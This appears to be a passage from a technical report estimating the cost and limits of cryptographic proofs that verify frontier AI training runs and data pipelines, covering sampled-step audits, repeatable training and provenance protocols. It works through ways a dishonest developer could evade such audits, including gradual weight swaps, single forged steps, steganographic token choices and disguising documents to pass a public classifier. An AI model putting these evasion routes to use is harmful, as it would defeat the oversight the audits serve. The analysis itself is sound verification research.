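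Training needs more precision than FlashProve's 4-bit weights provide. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and a typical update is much too small to move a weight from one to the next, so training has to keep a more precise copy of the weights. Rounding differences also matter more in training, because each one carries over into all later steps. In inference, a provider can avoid them by serving the integer model. The prover must also cover the backward pass and the optimiser, and link each training step to the next.

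If researchers solved all of this and a training prover reached FlashProve's throughput, proving a run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP would take about 4 million H100-years. That is well below the estimates based on existing training provers, but at $2 per GPU-hour it would still cost about $75 billion, compared with about $700 million for the training run itself.

### The speed-up needed for a 10% overhead

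Leaving recording aside, a run-level overhead of 10% on a full proof requires an overhead factor of 0.1.

| Overhead factor today | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 times |
| 1,000 | 10,000 times |
| 107 (FlashProve's throughput, if training provers could match it) | About 1,000 times |

Larger training runs do not change these numbers, because a proving budget set at 10% of the run grows with it. But if a developer has a fixed number of proving machines, frontier compute growth of four- to fivefold a year multiplies the required speed-up by 16 to 25 every two years.

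Between zkLLM's publication in 2024 and FlashProve's release in November 2026, the overhead factor for a forward pass fell from about 1,900 to about 107, or by a factor of three to four each year. At that rate, training provers would need roughly seven years to cut their overhead factor from 1,000 to 0.1, and eleven years from 100,000. Two systems are a weak basis for a trend, and progress could speed up if AI does more of the work. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports that Anthropic credits its model Claude with the improvements in the system.

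However, memory speed may keep the overhead from falling to 10%. For a matrix product the size of the Llama one, an A100 running at its peak would have about ten nanoseconds for each value in the proof at an overhead factor of 1,000, but only about one picosecond at a factor of 0.1, or 2.6 if training reaches only 40% of the peak. Reading one 16-bit number from the GPU's memory takes about 1.5 picoseconds, so even with 2.6 picoseconds the prover could read each value once but would have almost no time to commit to it.

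Larger microbatches could raise this allowance by up to five times, but that would still only be enough for a few passes over the data. A full proof at 10% overhead would therefore probably need a prover that does much of its work during training, while the values are still on the chip, and none of the provers described here works that way.

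## Does proving only sampled steps make the cost affordable?

A developer can reduce the compute needed for proving, without a faster prover, by proving only a few randomly chosen training steps. In the formula for run-level overhead, $p\,f+r$, sampling shrinks $p$, the share of the run that the developer proves, but doesn't change the overhead factor $f$. This can bring the compute for proving down to a few percent of the run's compute or less. However, the auditor can only rely on catching cheating that affects a noticeable share of the run, and the developer has to keep records throughout training so that it can prove any step later.

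### Committing first, sampling later

If the developer knew in advance which steps it would have to prove, it could cheat in all the others. The two sides therefore act in a fixed order:

1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the data, the initial weights and the procedure. The auditor picks a random number, the seed, and publishes a commitment to it.
2. After every step, the developer publishes a hash of the new weights and of selected intermediate values. Each hash also covers the one before it, so the developer cannot change an old entry later.
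3. When training ends, the auditor signs the last hash, which freezes the record, and only then reveals the seed.
4. Both sides compute the list of sampled steps from the seed, and the developer proves those steps.

A developer that cannot open a sampled record fails the audit. If the auditor drew another sample instead, a cheater could claim that a disk had failed whenever the auditor picked a forged step.

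Proving only sampled steps is an older idea than the current provers. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, VeriML and a similar system, zkMLaaS, proved only the training iterations that a random challenge selected.

Suppose a share $q$ of the steps deviates from the stated procedure. One random check misses with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent checks all miss with probability $(1-q)^n$. The auditor therefore catches the cheater with probability

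$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

For a 95% chance of sampling at least one deviating step, $n$ has to be about $3/q$, which is 30 checks if a tenth of the steps deviate and 300 if one in a hundred does. This number doesn't depend on the length of the run. Three hundred checks work as well for a million steps as for ten thousand, so sampling adds proportionally less computation to longer runs.

### A million steps with 1% to spend

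*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a target of keeping the cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. If proofs can use 1% of the compute of a million-step training run, and proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it, the developer can prove ten steps.

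| Steps proved | Cost at an overhead factor of 1,000 | Chance of catching a 10% deviation | 1% deviation | 0.1% deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% of the run | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 30% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 100% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

At an overhead factor of a million, compute equal to 1% of the run is enough to prove only a hundredth of one step, so the developer has to prove units smaller than a step. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, a batch of 16 million tokens has about 7,800 microbatches of 2,048 tokens, so a hundredth of a step is 78 microbatches. If 1% of all microbatches deviate, checking 78 at random has a 54% chance of catching the cheater. That is a higher chance than checking ten whole steps gives at a factor of 1,000, even though the developer proves a thousand times less training.

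Smaller units can make some cheating harder to catch, though. If a developer slips one forbidden microbatch into every step, a proof of any whole step would expose it. But because only one microbatch in 7,800 is bad, 78 random checks of single microbatches would find one about 1% of the time. Smaller units also need more commitments, because the developer must publish a hash at every boundary where a proof might start or end.

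### Checking the GPU's own arithmetic

The most detailed plan for a sampled proof is the June 2026 blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. They sample single entries of matrix products, the smallest possible unit. Their design applies to dense pretraining. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, with an assumed training budget of $100 million.

During training, a background process on the GPUs computes Merkle roots for six sets of values in every layer: the layer's input and output, the three inputs to attention, and attention's result. These roots alone would not show that the recorded run took place, since a developer could publish a consistent record of a fake run while its GPUs trained something else. The blueprint therefore adds an independent device on the cables between machines, which hashes the traffic as it passes. A sampled value that travelled over the network must match both the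 developer's root and the device's. The device cannot see traffic between GPUs inside one machine. Nobody has yet found a stable way to match bytes on the cable to entries in a matrix, because the communication software changes its byte layout with its settings.

When the auditor challenges a step, the developer's GPUs run it again from the stored weights and pass the results to a checking program. The program confirms that the values match the published roots and recalculates a random selection of them, without repeating the training. It runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that the program ran correctly.

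Freivalds' check rejects correct floating-point products, so the blueprint recalculates each selected entry as the GPU did, one multiply-add at a time. Each multiply-add takes about 90 constraints, with 30 to 50 for multiplying two 16-bit numbers and 40 to 60 for adding the result to a 32-bit sum and rounding it.

The number of entries comes from the same sampling formula. To miss a deviation in 1% of a product's entries with a probability of only $10^{-20}$, the auditor needs

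$$k=\frac{\ln(10^{20})}{0.01}\approx 4{,}605$$

entries. Each entry of the Llama product of 2,048 by 16,384 by 16,384 is a sum of 16,384 multiplications and takes about 1.5 million constraints. Checking 4,605 of them takes 6.8 billion, about 7,000 times fewer than checking all 34 million. Attention is harder to sample because the GPU never stores its intermediate values, so each entry needs a recalculation over the whole text. The blueprint checks only 500 entries there.

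With both passes included, a layer takes about $2.1\times10^{11}$ constraints and all 126 layers take $2.6\times10^{13}$. At a million constraints per second per GPU, proving them would take 1,024 GPUs about 7 hours and cost about $14,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a mixture of small and large challenges:

| Challenge | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Price | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
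| One operation, such as a matrix product | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. Nearly all of the blueprint's overall overhead of 2 to 10% therefore comes from recording, and most of the recording overhead comes from making the training repeatable.

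Only a small part of this budget rests on measurements:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from repeatable training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight Llama model with eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated; a simpler test program slowed training by 1.6–3.3% |
| Constraints per multiply-add | About 90 | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed per GPU | One million constraints per second | Assumed, and possibly optimistic |
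| Price of a full step | $14,000 | Calculated from the two rows above |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about 36 months. They call proving backpropagation (the backward pass) their riskiest milestone. In 2023, *zkDL* proved the backward pass of a 10-million-weight network using fixed-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write in one place that nobody has demonstrated this for a million parameters or more, which is true only for proofs of the GPU's native floating-point arithmetic.

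### A real batch has millions of tokens

The $14,000 price appears to cover one microbatch rather than a complete step. Each entry in a weight matrix's gradient, $X^{\top}G$, is a sum over every token in the batch. The blueprint budgets for sums of 2,048 terms, the number of tokens in a microbatch, but a batch of 16 million tokens requires sums of 16 million terms.

One entry of a weight gradient then takes $16{,}000{,}000\times90$, or 1.44 billion, constraints. Llama 3.1 405B has seven large weight matrices in each of its 126 layers, so the total for 4,605 entries per matrix is

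$$1.44\times10^{9}\times4{,}605\times882\approx5.8\times10^{15}.$$

At the blueprint's proving speed, that would take 1,024 GPUs 68 days and cost about $3.3 million. The ten full-step challenges would cost $33 million, a third of the training budget, instead of $140,000. A challenge for one layer's backward pass would rise from $60 to about $26,000.

A developer could avoid most of this increase by committing to partial sums. Suppose 128 groups of GPUs each process a 128th of the batch, and each group publishes a root for its share of the gradient. An entry in one group's gradient is then a sum over 125,000 tokens, and proving one group's work costs roughly $40,000. The developer would also have to show separately that the 128 shares add up to the gradient the optimiser used. This takes little proving, but each GPU would have to hash about 6 more gigabytes at every step.

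The auditor could also sample 460 entries instead of 4,605. This would cut the computation tenfold, and a single product in which 1% of entries are wrong would go undetected 1% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing an error inside a step to $10^{-20}$ adds little when the auditor is much more likely to have left the faulty steps out of the sample.

The blueprint's estimate of how much sampling reduces the work also needs correcting. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an 82,000-fold reduction from $5.5\times10^{18}$ constraints without sampling. Their assumptions imply $2.2\times10^{17}$ constraints without sampling, and with that figure the reduction is about 8,500-fold. For a whole batch, the proof would need about $1.8\times10^{21}$ constraints without sampling, and sampling 4,605 entries per product would reduce that by a factor of about 300,000.

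The budget allows six Merkle openings per sampled entry, which also looks too low. An entry of the Llama product depends on 32,768 input numbers, and opening each one separately, at the budgeted 1,500 constraints, would take 49 million constraints, over 30 times as many as the arithmetic. In the worked example, the developer opens a whole row at once, which solves the problem for the forward pass, although the proof must then hash the entire row. The weight gradient needs columns of the same matrix, so the developer would have to publish a second tree arranged by column.

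Most of the remaining cost comes from proving floating-point arithmetic. A training step on a batch of 16 million tokens takes about 27 H100-hours. A fixed-point proof of every operation in that step, at an overhead factor of 1,000, would take 27,000 GPU-hours and cost $54,000. The floating-point proof costs 60 times as much and checks only a tiny sample. If someone built a prover for full pretraining with that overhead, a developer willing to train in fixed point could afford to prove many more sampled steps.

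### What an audit of this size would catch

In their security analysis, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that the auditor samples 1,000 steps. If 1% of steps are corrupt, the sample has only a 0.004% chance of missing them all. But at $14,000 per step, 1,000 full-step proofs cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget, and at the whole-batch price they cost $3.3 billion. The 0.33% budget pays for ten full steps, which have a 10% chance of including a corrupt one at the same corruption rate.

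The 10,000 challenges that take less compute help if the cheating alters many matrix products. If the developer alters every product in 1% of the steps, the challenges will almost certainly detect it. The chance of detection falls to 55% if the developer alters one layer in those steps, and to 4% if it alters only one of the roughly 2,600 matrix products in each. A developer that trains on a forbidden batch but is otherwise honest produces a step in which every matrix product is correct and only the link between the batch and the committed dataset is false. An auditor has to check that link separately.

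Checking that a developer stayed under a cap on training compute takes far fewer proofs. If the model is wider than the developer declared, its weight matrices have the wrong shape and the first opening fails. Extra training steps produce extra traffic between machines, which the network device counts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit that checks only the cap would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

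Sampling entries also limits how small a deviation an audit can find. With 4,605 entries, the chance of catching a deviation is 99% if it affects 0.1% of a product's entries, 37% at 0.01% and 5% at 0.001%. For attention, with 500 entries, the chance is only 39% at 0.1%.

Sampling is least likely to catch a single forged step. Suppose a developer trains a forbidden model elsewhere and, at one step of the official run, replaces the official weights with the forbidden ones. All other steps are genuine. If the run has a million steps, the chance that a random sample includes the forged one is 0.001% for a sample of ten and 0.1% for a sample of 1,000. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer would have to prove 95% of the run.

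The auditor could watch for sudden jumps by opening a few random weights after every step, which takes very little proving, but the developer could avoid such jumps by making the change gradually. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. With a learning rate of 0.0001, moving between weights that differ by 0.02 takes 200 steps, each small enough to look normal. A sample of 1,000 steps would include at least one of them 18% of the time.

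An 18% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worthwhile if that chance times the penalty exceeds the developer's expected gain. Cankaya argues that a cheater who needs to stay hidden is much easier to deter than one who attacks openly, because one detection ends the scheme. An 18% chance of losing the right to operate might deter a company, but it might not deter a government that expects a decisive military advantage.

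Deterrence also requires that a failed check be evidence of cheating, but chips sometimes make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. The error does not recur when the developer reruns the affected step, so the results no longer match the published hashes and an honest developer fails the check. At the upper end, with one error per 1,000 steps, an audit of ten whole steps would include an error about 1% of the time, and an audit of 1,000 steps 63% of the time. The auditor would then need an agreed way to tell faults from fraud. Cankaya warns that cheaters could otherwise pass off violations as malfunctions, while treating every fault as a violation would quickly destroy an agreement.

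### Making training repeatable

A developer that reruns a challenged step must get exactly the same bits, or the hashes will not match. Ordinary training doesn't reproduce the same bits, mainly because many groups of threads on a GPU add to the same gradient in whatever order they finish, and the order affects rounding.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues forced a fixed order for the 7-billion-weight model. With texts of 2,048 tokens, a step slowed by 1.6%, from 531.8 to 540.3 milliseconds. The slowdown was 3.9% at 4,096 tokens and 8.2% at 8,192. Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, which takes up a growing share of the work as texts get longer. The ordinary matrix products account for only about 0.8%.

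Newer attention programs have reduced this overhead. *DASH* (2026) reports that fixing the order in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program, lowers the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. Its scheduling makes the repeatable backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) makes the order irrelevant. Before adding, each group of threads rounds its contribution to a whole number on a common scale, and sums of whole numbers are the same in any order. On an H100, this repeatable backward pass runs 1.05 times as fast as the fastest non-repeatable one. If the result holds up on large clusters, recording might take only 1 to 3% of a run's compute.

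Large developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeatable programs for training and inference with "minimal performance overhead". The developers use these programs to find faults and keep training stable.

Repeatability could still slow training significantly under tensor parallelism, where several GPUs in one machine share each matrix product and then add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the default method for this addition is not repeatable for large messages, and that the two repeatable methods reduce communication bandwidth by 64% and 89%. The first could add 6 to 10% to the time per step, unless the communication overlaps with other work. They propose a custom program instead, and their measured range of 1.6 to 8.2% does not account for this problem.

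In reinforcement learning, the developer must also be able to reproduce the text the model generates. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for this, down from 61.5% in an earlier implementation. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a negligible slowdown for its own method.

Matching hashes requires only repeatable results, but a floating-point proof also requires the chip's exact rounding rules. NVIDIA's tensor cores add numbers in a particular order and internal precision. *Hawkeye* (2026) recovers these rules through targeted tests on the chips, then reproduces their matrix products bit for bit on a CPU. The blueprint's estimate of 90 constraints assumes a simple chain of additions, each rounded in the standard way. If the chip adds in a different pattern, the checker has to follow that pattern or it will reject honestly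 computed results.

The hashing estimate also needs to be tested on real hardware. For every microbatch, the developer has to hash about 35 gigabytes of intermediate values. The blueprint assumes a GPU can hash 80 to 120 gigabytes per second, but doesn't state whether that speed applies to Poseidon, the proof-friendly hash that the design requires. For other kinds of chips, it gives Poseidon speeds below 1 gigabyte per second. If a GPU ran Poseidon at 10 gigabytes per second, hashing each microbatch would take 3.5 seconds, compared with about 12 seconds of GPU time for training on it.

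### Keeping or recreating old weights

To prove a sampled step, the developer needs the weights from just before it. Each snapshot of Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes, so storing snapshots for the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, which is little for a large cluster. But the cluster completes a step about every six seconds, so 100 steps cover less than ten minutes of training.

These snapshots are also too small for a proof that includes the optimiser, because Adam needs three numbers per weight, usually stored at four bytes each. A complete snapshot therefore takes 4.9 terabytes, and 100 of them take nearly 500 terabytes.

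If the auditor reveals the seed only after training, the developer must be able to go back to any step. It could save a complete snapshot every 1,000 steps, which would take 4.9 petabytes in total, and repeat the steps in between when necessary. Reaching a random step would then take 500 steps of training on average and cost about $27,000, more than the blueprint's price for the proof itself. The proposed mixture has over 10,000 challenges, or about ten for every snapshot, so the developer would have to repeat about nine-tenths of the run. The repeated steps would also stop matching the record after a silent error. At one error per 1,000 steps, most pairs of consecutive snapshots would have an error between them.

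Auditing in short windows avoids this. The auditor commits to a new seed for each window, for example every 100 steps, and reveals it as soon as the developer has frozen the record for those steps. The developer keeps the data for the sampled steps until it has proved them and deletes the rest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe this version but note that their security result does not apply to it. Their cost table includes the 81 terabytes of storage needed for a short window, while their security analysis assumes a single audit after the run, which would require more.

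### A million-fold overhead for inference

A 2026 test of inference on tiny models suggests that a very high overhead factor can still be acceptable. A researcher measured how long it takes to prove that a committed model produced a given output token. With the GPU's exact floating-point arithmetic, as modelled by *Hawkeye*, the proof took more than a million times as long as the forward pass.

The researcher argued that sampling makes this tolerable. A data centre that sets aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs could prove one token in a billion. An operator that secretly used its chips for something else could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before the auditor caught it. At a few bytes per token, that is a few gigabytes of hidden output. The researcher later raised the estimate to tens of terabytes, because generating each token also produces about 30 kilobytes of values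 that are stored for later steps, but still considered that amount acceptable.

In reply, another researcher said that, according to experts in zero-knowledge proofs, the proof for a new token has to cover all the text before it, so 10,000 tokens of context would make the work 10,000 times greater. The first researcher answered that the operator can publish hashes of the stored values from earlier tokens, so that each proof covers one step of generation and takes those values as given. Another solution is to prove an entire generated text at once instead of starting again for every token, as Xia and colleagues report some newer provers now do.

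Two other concerns came up in the same exchange. The operator might need to reproduce its results more exactly for a proof than for a simple re-run. Proof systems have also had bugs in which missing constraints let a prover get false statements accepted, and sampling more steps does not help if the checker accepts a false proof.

An integer version of the model was about ten times as fast to prove. But its probabilities differ slightly from the floating-point model's, which left the operator enough freedom in choosing tokens to hide about 0.3 bits of information in each one.

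The argument works for inference because each false token does little harm and a cheater therefore needs an enormous number of them, but in pretraining a few hundred forged steps can replace the whole model. With the same 0.1% budget and overhead factor, a developer could prove about 16,000 of Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens, or eight microbatches. If 200 of the run's million steps were forged, eight random checks would find a forged step less than 0.2% of the time.

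## What does proving only the data pipeline cost, and what does it leave out?

A developer can leave the training steps out of the proof and prove only how it prepared the data. Much of what regulators and rights holders want to know is about the data, such as whether the corpus contains a certain book or whether a safety filter ran on every document. Preparing data also takes far less computation than training, so the proof can require little computation even if its overhead factor is high. But such a proof covers files on a disk and does not show which files the GPUs trained on.

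The data pipeline has six stages. The developer collects raw documents, mostly by copying web pages, and filters out unwanted ones. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. Tokenisation turns the text into numbered tokens. Shuffling puts the texts in a random order, and batching divides them into the portions used in each training step.

### What a developer can prove about the data alone

If the 15.6 trillion training tokens of Llama 3.1 405B came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 15.6 billion documents. The developer would put these documents in a Merkle tree with 34 levels and publish the root.

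To prove that a document is in the corpus, the developer hashes it inside the proof and then computes the 34 hashes on the path to the root. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count about 75 constraints for each call of a proof-friendly hash such as Poseidon. If each call takes in eight tokens, a 1,000-token document needs 125 calls and the path needs 34, for a total of about 12,000 constraints. At their assumed rate of one million constraints per GPU-second, the proof takes 12 milliseconds on one GPU.

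A developer can also prove that a document is absent from the corpus by sorting the leaves by hash and opening the two neighbouring leaves whose hashes fall on either side of the document's. It must prove once that the whole list is in order. But changing a single comma changes the hash completely, so the proof rules out only an exact copy. A novelist would learn very little from it about whether some version of her book is in the corpus.

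Exact matching works better for showing that all records come from an authorised set. The owner of the records, such as a hospital, publishes the root of its own tree, and the developer proves that every training record is in both the owner's tree and the developer's. This proof fails for any record the developer has altered, because the altered version is not in the owner's tree. For 15.6 billion documents, proving membership in the owner's tree adds about 11,000 GPU-hours.

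The developer can also prove that the batch order follows from a committed seed. A keyed permutation turns each position in the training order into a document number, so the prover can check one position without sorting the whole list. At four hash calls per position, checking all positions takes about 1,300 GPU-hours. The developer should not choose the seed, since it could try many and keep the order it preferred. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the developer publishes a sorted list of commitments and then takes the order from a public source of timestamped random bits.

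Tokenisation is easiest to prove by working backwards from the tokens to the text. The prover looks up each token's spelling in a public table and shows that the spellings, joined in order, match the committed text, without repeating the tokeniser's work. One lookup per token, at about 15 constraints each, takes 65,000 GPU-hours. The developer still has some freedom in choosing the tokens, because several token sequences can spell the same text.

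Of the pipeline's stages, cryptography helps least with data collection. A hash shows that the developer held a file, but unless the source signs the file, the hash cannot show that it came from a particular website or that its author consented.

### Hashing the whole corpus

At four bytes per token, the corpus takes up 62.4 terabytes. A processor with built-in SHA-256 instructions needs about 1.9 cycles per byte, so one core at 3 GHz would hash the corpus in 11 hours. Committing to a frontier corpus takes only tens of core-hours, even with the original text included.

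A secret proof about every document requires much more work, because the prover must connect each document it examines to the published root and therefore has to do the hashing in constraints. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 7,500 constraints for each block:

$$\frac{62.4\times10^{12}}{64}\times7{,}500\approx7.3\times10^{15}\ \text{constraints}.$$

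At the assumed speed, hashing would take about 2 million GPU-hours. The training run takes about 26 million at 40% of the GPUs' peak throughput, so hashing alone would add 8% to the run's compute, or $4 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

With Poseidon, the same job takes 20,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours, or around 0.1% of the run, depending on whether each call hashes sixteen tokens or eight. Poseidon takes less work to prove because it is built from multiplications in the finite field that the proof uses, whereas SHA-256 shuffles and compares bits, which is fast on a processor but takes many steps in a finite field. Poseidon is slower than SHA-256 outside the proof, but a developer hashes its corpus only once.

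The developer can't always choose the hash function, though. If a library or data broker has already published SHA-256 hashes of its files, the developer has to prove the SHA-256 computation for those files to connect them to its own tree.

The assumed proving speed looks reasonable for a computation as regular as hashing. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based prover that took 463 seconds on a server CPU to commit to $2^{28}$ values and prove a claim about them, a rate of about 580,000 values per second.

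### Filters and near-duplicates

The computation needed for a filter proof depends partly on which mistake the auditor wants to rule out. The developer can show that no unwanted document got through by running the filter only on the documents it kept. Showing that it did not also drop documents that should have passed, such as one side of a political argument, requires running the filter on everything it collected, which can be many times more.

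Simple rules about length or forbidden words add little to the hashing. But developers also filter with neural networks that score each document for quality or danger. A classifier with $N_c$ weights takes about $2N_c$ FLOP per token, while training a model with $N$ weights takes $6N$. If proving the classifier has an overhead factor of $f$, the proof's share of the run's compute is

$$\frac{2N_c\,f}{6N}=\frac{N_c\,f}{3N}.$$

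If proving a classifier's run takes 1,000 times as much compute as the run itself, proving a classifier with 100 million weights would add 8% to the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Proving one with 1.2 billion weights would take as much compute as the training run. At the efficiency of FlashProve, the fastest inference prover so far, the smaller classifier would add 0.9%, but FlashProve is fast partly because of the wide matrices in large models. The classifier can avoid problems with floating-point rounding because the developer can run it in integers from the start.

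Proving that near-duplicates were removed takes more computation than proving that exact copies were, which requires only a sorted list of hashes in which no two neighbours are equal. MinHash, a common method for finding near-duplicates, applies a set of hash functions (128, for example) to every short run of words in a document and keeps the smallest result for each function. Two documents with a lot of text in common will share many of these minima. The prover has to show that no run of words gives a smaller result than the claimed minimum, which takes about two lookups per function and token. With 128 functions, that is 3,840 constraints per token.

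| Statement about the whole training corpus | GPU-hours | Share of the run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| The batch order follows from the seed | 1,300 | Under 0.01% |
| The documents match a Poseidon root | 20,000–40,000 | About 0.1% |
| The tokens spell out the text | 65,000 | 0.2% |
| The documents match a SHA-256 root | 2 million | 8% |
| Every document passes a classifier with 100 million weights | 2.2 million | 8% |
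| The MinHash values are correct | 17 million | 63% |
| Every document passes a classifier with 1 billion weights | 22 million | 82% |

These figures are calculated from assumed speeds, and a prover built for one of these jobs could be much faster. The order of the rows is more reliable than the figures themselves.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid most of this work by sampling documents. The developer runs a public classifier inside the proof on randomly chosen entries of the committed dataset, and a statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, converts the share it flags into a limit for the whole corpus. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ except with probability $\delta$, the sample needs

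$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

documents. For an error of one percentage point and a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, $n$ is about 69,000. Proving the smaller classifier on that many documents takes about 10 GPU-hours.

This is very little computation for checking a claim such as "less than 2% of the corpus is pornography", but sampling can't show that something is absent. If the classifier flags none of the 69,000 sampled documents, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the corpus contains fewer than about 680,000 documents the classifier would flag, and a single document could contain instructions for making a nerve agent. If the classifier is public, the developer can also test ways of disguising a document until the classifier fails to flag it.

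### Systems that tie a model to its records

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) starts with the example of a bank that suspects a fintech company of training on stolen customer records. The bank cannot show the records to an auditor without risking another breach of privacy law. In Sharma's protocol, the bank instead publishes a commitment to the records. The company commits to its training data, proves its training steps, and gives the auditor a proof, for each training record, of whether it is in the bank's set.

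The tests used linear and logistic regression on credit-card data, with up to 23 features and 256 records per batch. Proving a training step took up to about 3 seconds, and the membership check added 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes per record, regardless of the dataset's size. The check identified every record from the bank and produced no false matches. At that rate, checking 15.6 billion documents would take only about 20,000 hours on the test machine, but the membership proofs would fill 312 terabytes, five times the size of the corpus. A thief could also avoid a match by slightly altering each stolen record.

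The protocol has a more basic gap, which Sharma names as the first priority for future work. The company commits to its data twice, by column for the training proof and by row for the membership check, but the protocol doesn't force the two commitments to contain the same numbers. A dishonest company could commit to the stolen records for the training proof and to harmless ones for the membership check.

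A similar gap runs through the whole design of a system for language models that Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, built to prove where a model's data came from without proving the training. A trusted authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of its dataset that includes the root of a hash tree. The provider fine-tunes a base model with weights $W_0$ on the dataset, obtains new weights $W$, and computes for every layer

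$$\Delta W=W-W_0,\qquad B=\langle\Delta W,v\rangle .$$

Here $v$ is a random-looking vector that the provider derives from the secret numbers that hide its commitments to the description and the signature. The number $B$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $\Delta W$ and $v$. With each answer from the model, the provider proves that the signature is valid and that it computed $\Delta W$ and $B$ correctly.

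None of these checks involves the contents of the dataset. A provider with a valid signature for the hospital's records could fine-tune on scraped forum posts, subtract $W_0$ from the result, and pass every check. The security proof does not rule this out, because its definition of forgery covers only proofs containing a signature on a description that the authority never signed. The protocol therefore does not establish that the model was exposed to the authorised data, although Namazi and colleagues claim that a valid proof implies this.

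The reported times are also hard to interpret. The provider needs 0.84 to 1.45 seconds on a laptop for 8 to 32 layers of a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 800 medical questions. The same three times, identical to the hundredth of a millisecond, are also reported for one, two and three datasets, while a comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds. The tests with several datasets covered only 800,000 weights, which may be why the proofs were so fast. At the speed of the server CPU in the survey by Xia and colleagues, a proof about 8 billion committed values would take nearly four hours.

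Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZkAudit, closes this gap by also proving the training, which adds the usual overhead of a training proof. An outsider can then send the developer any function of the data and weights, such as a count of copyrighted works, and receive the answer with a proof. For a small image network, proving one update on a single image takes between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. Whole audits cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The developer also publishes a commitment for every record. At 32 bytes each, the commitments for the Llama corpus would take up 500 gigabytes.

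*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also ties each update to committed data. Xia and colleagues report only a total time for each step, but the data checks are probably a tiny part of it, since opening a 2,048-token text in a Poseidon tree takes about 22,000 constraints, or 0.02 seconds at the speed assumed above. Tying a training proof to the dataset therefore adds almost no computation.

### From the corpus to the weights

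A developer can prove everything in the table for a clean corpus and still train on a different one. It can also add a few billion tokens of stolen text to the clean corpus, which is harder to notice because the model will still learn everything the clean corpus should have taught it. The pipeline proof would be the same whatever the developer trained on, since it contains no weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a partial repair that uses the Merkle root of the first layer's input, one of the roots the developer publishes at every step. This input consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token. After the record is frozen, the auditor picks $Q$ random positions in the run, and the developer must show that the input at each position matches the document that the committed seed assigns to it.

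If the run used $\alpha$ times as much data as the developer declared, a random position holds declared data with probability $1/\alpha$. All $Q$ openings succeed with probability $\alpha^{-Q}$, so the auditor detects the excess with probability

$$1-\alpha^{-Q}.$$

| Undeclared data, compared with the declared 15.6 trillion tokens | $\alpha$ | Openings for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
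| Nine times as much | 10 | 2 |
| The same amount | 2 | 7 |
| A tenth | 1.1 | 49 |
| A hundredth (156 billion tokens) | 1.01 | 463 |
| A ten-thousandth (1.6 billion tokens) | 1.0001 | 46,000 |
| 10 million tokens | 1.00000064 | 7.2 million |

Even the last row takes little compute. An embedding in Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 numbers, and hashing it together with the matching row of the embedding table takes about 300,000 constraints. At 0.3 seconds each, 7.2 million openings take about 600 GPU-hours. Storage is harder, because the embedding table takes up about 4 gigabytes and changes at every step. The developer would have to answer the challenges in short windows during training, before it deletes the old tables.

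The formula counts all tokens equally, but some influence the model more than others. Developers often save their best data for the end of a run, and a dishonest developer could put forbidden data there too. The auditor can sample more positions from the last steps, but she must decide to do so before the record is frozen.

She also has to be sure that the developer published every training step. If the developer trains on extra data in unpublished steps, there is no commitment to open for that data. The blueprint's network device would detect such steps on the cluster it monitors, but not later fine-tuning elsewhere. To detect that fine-tuning, someone has to compare the deployed weights with the ones the developer committed to at the end of the run.

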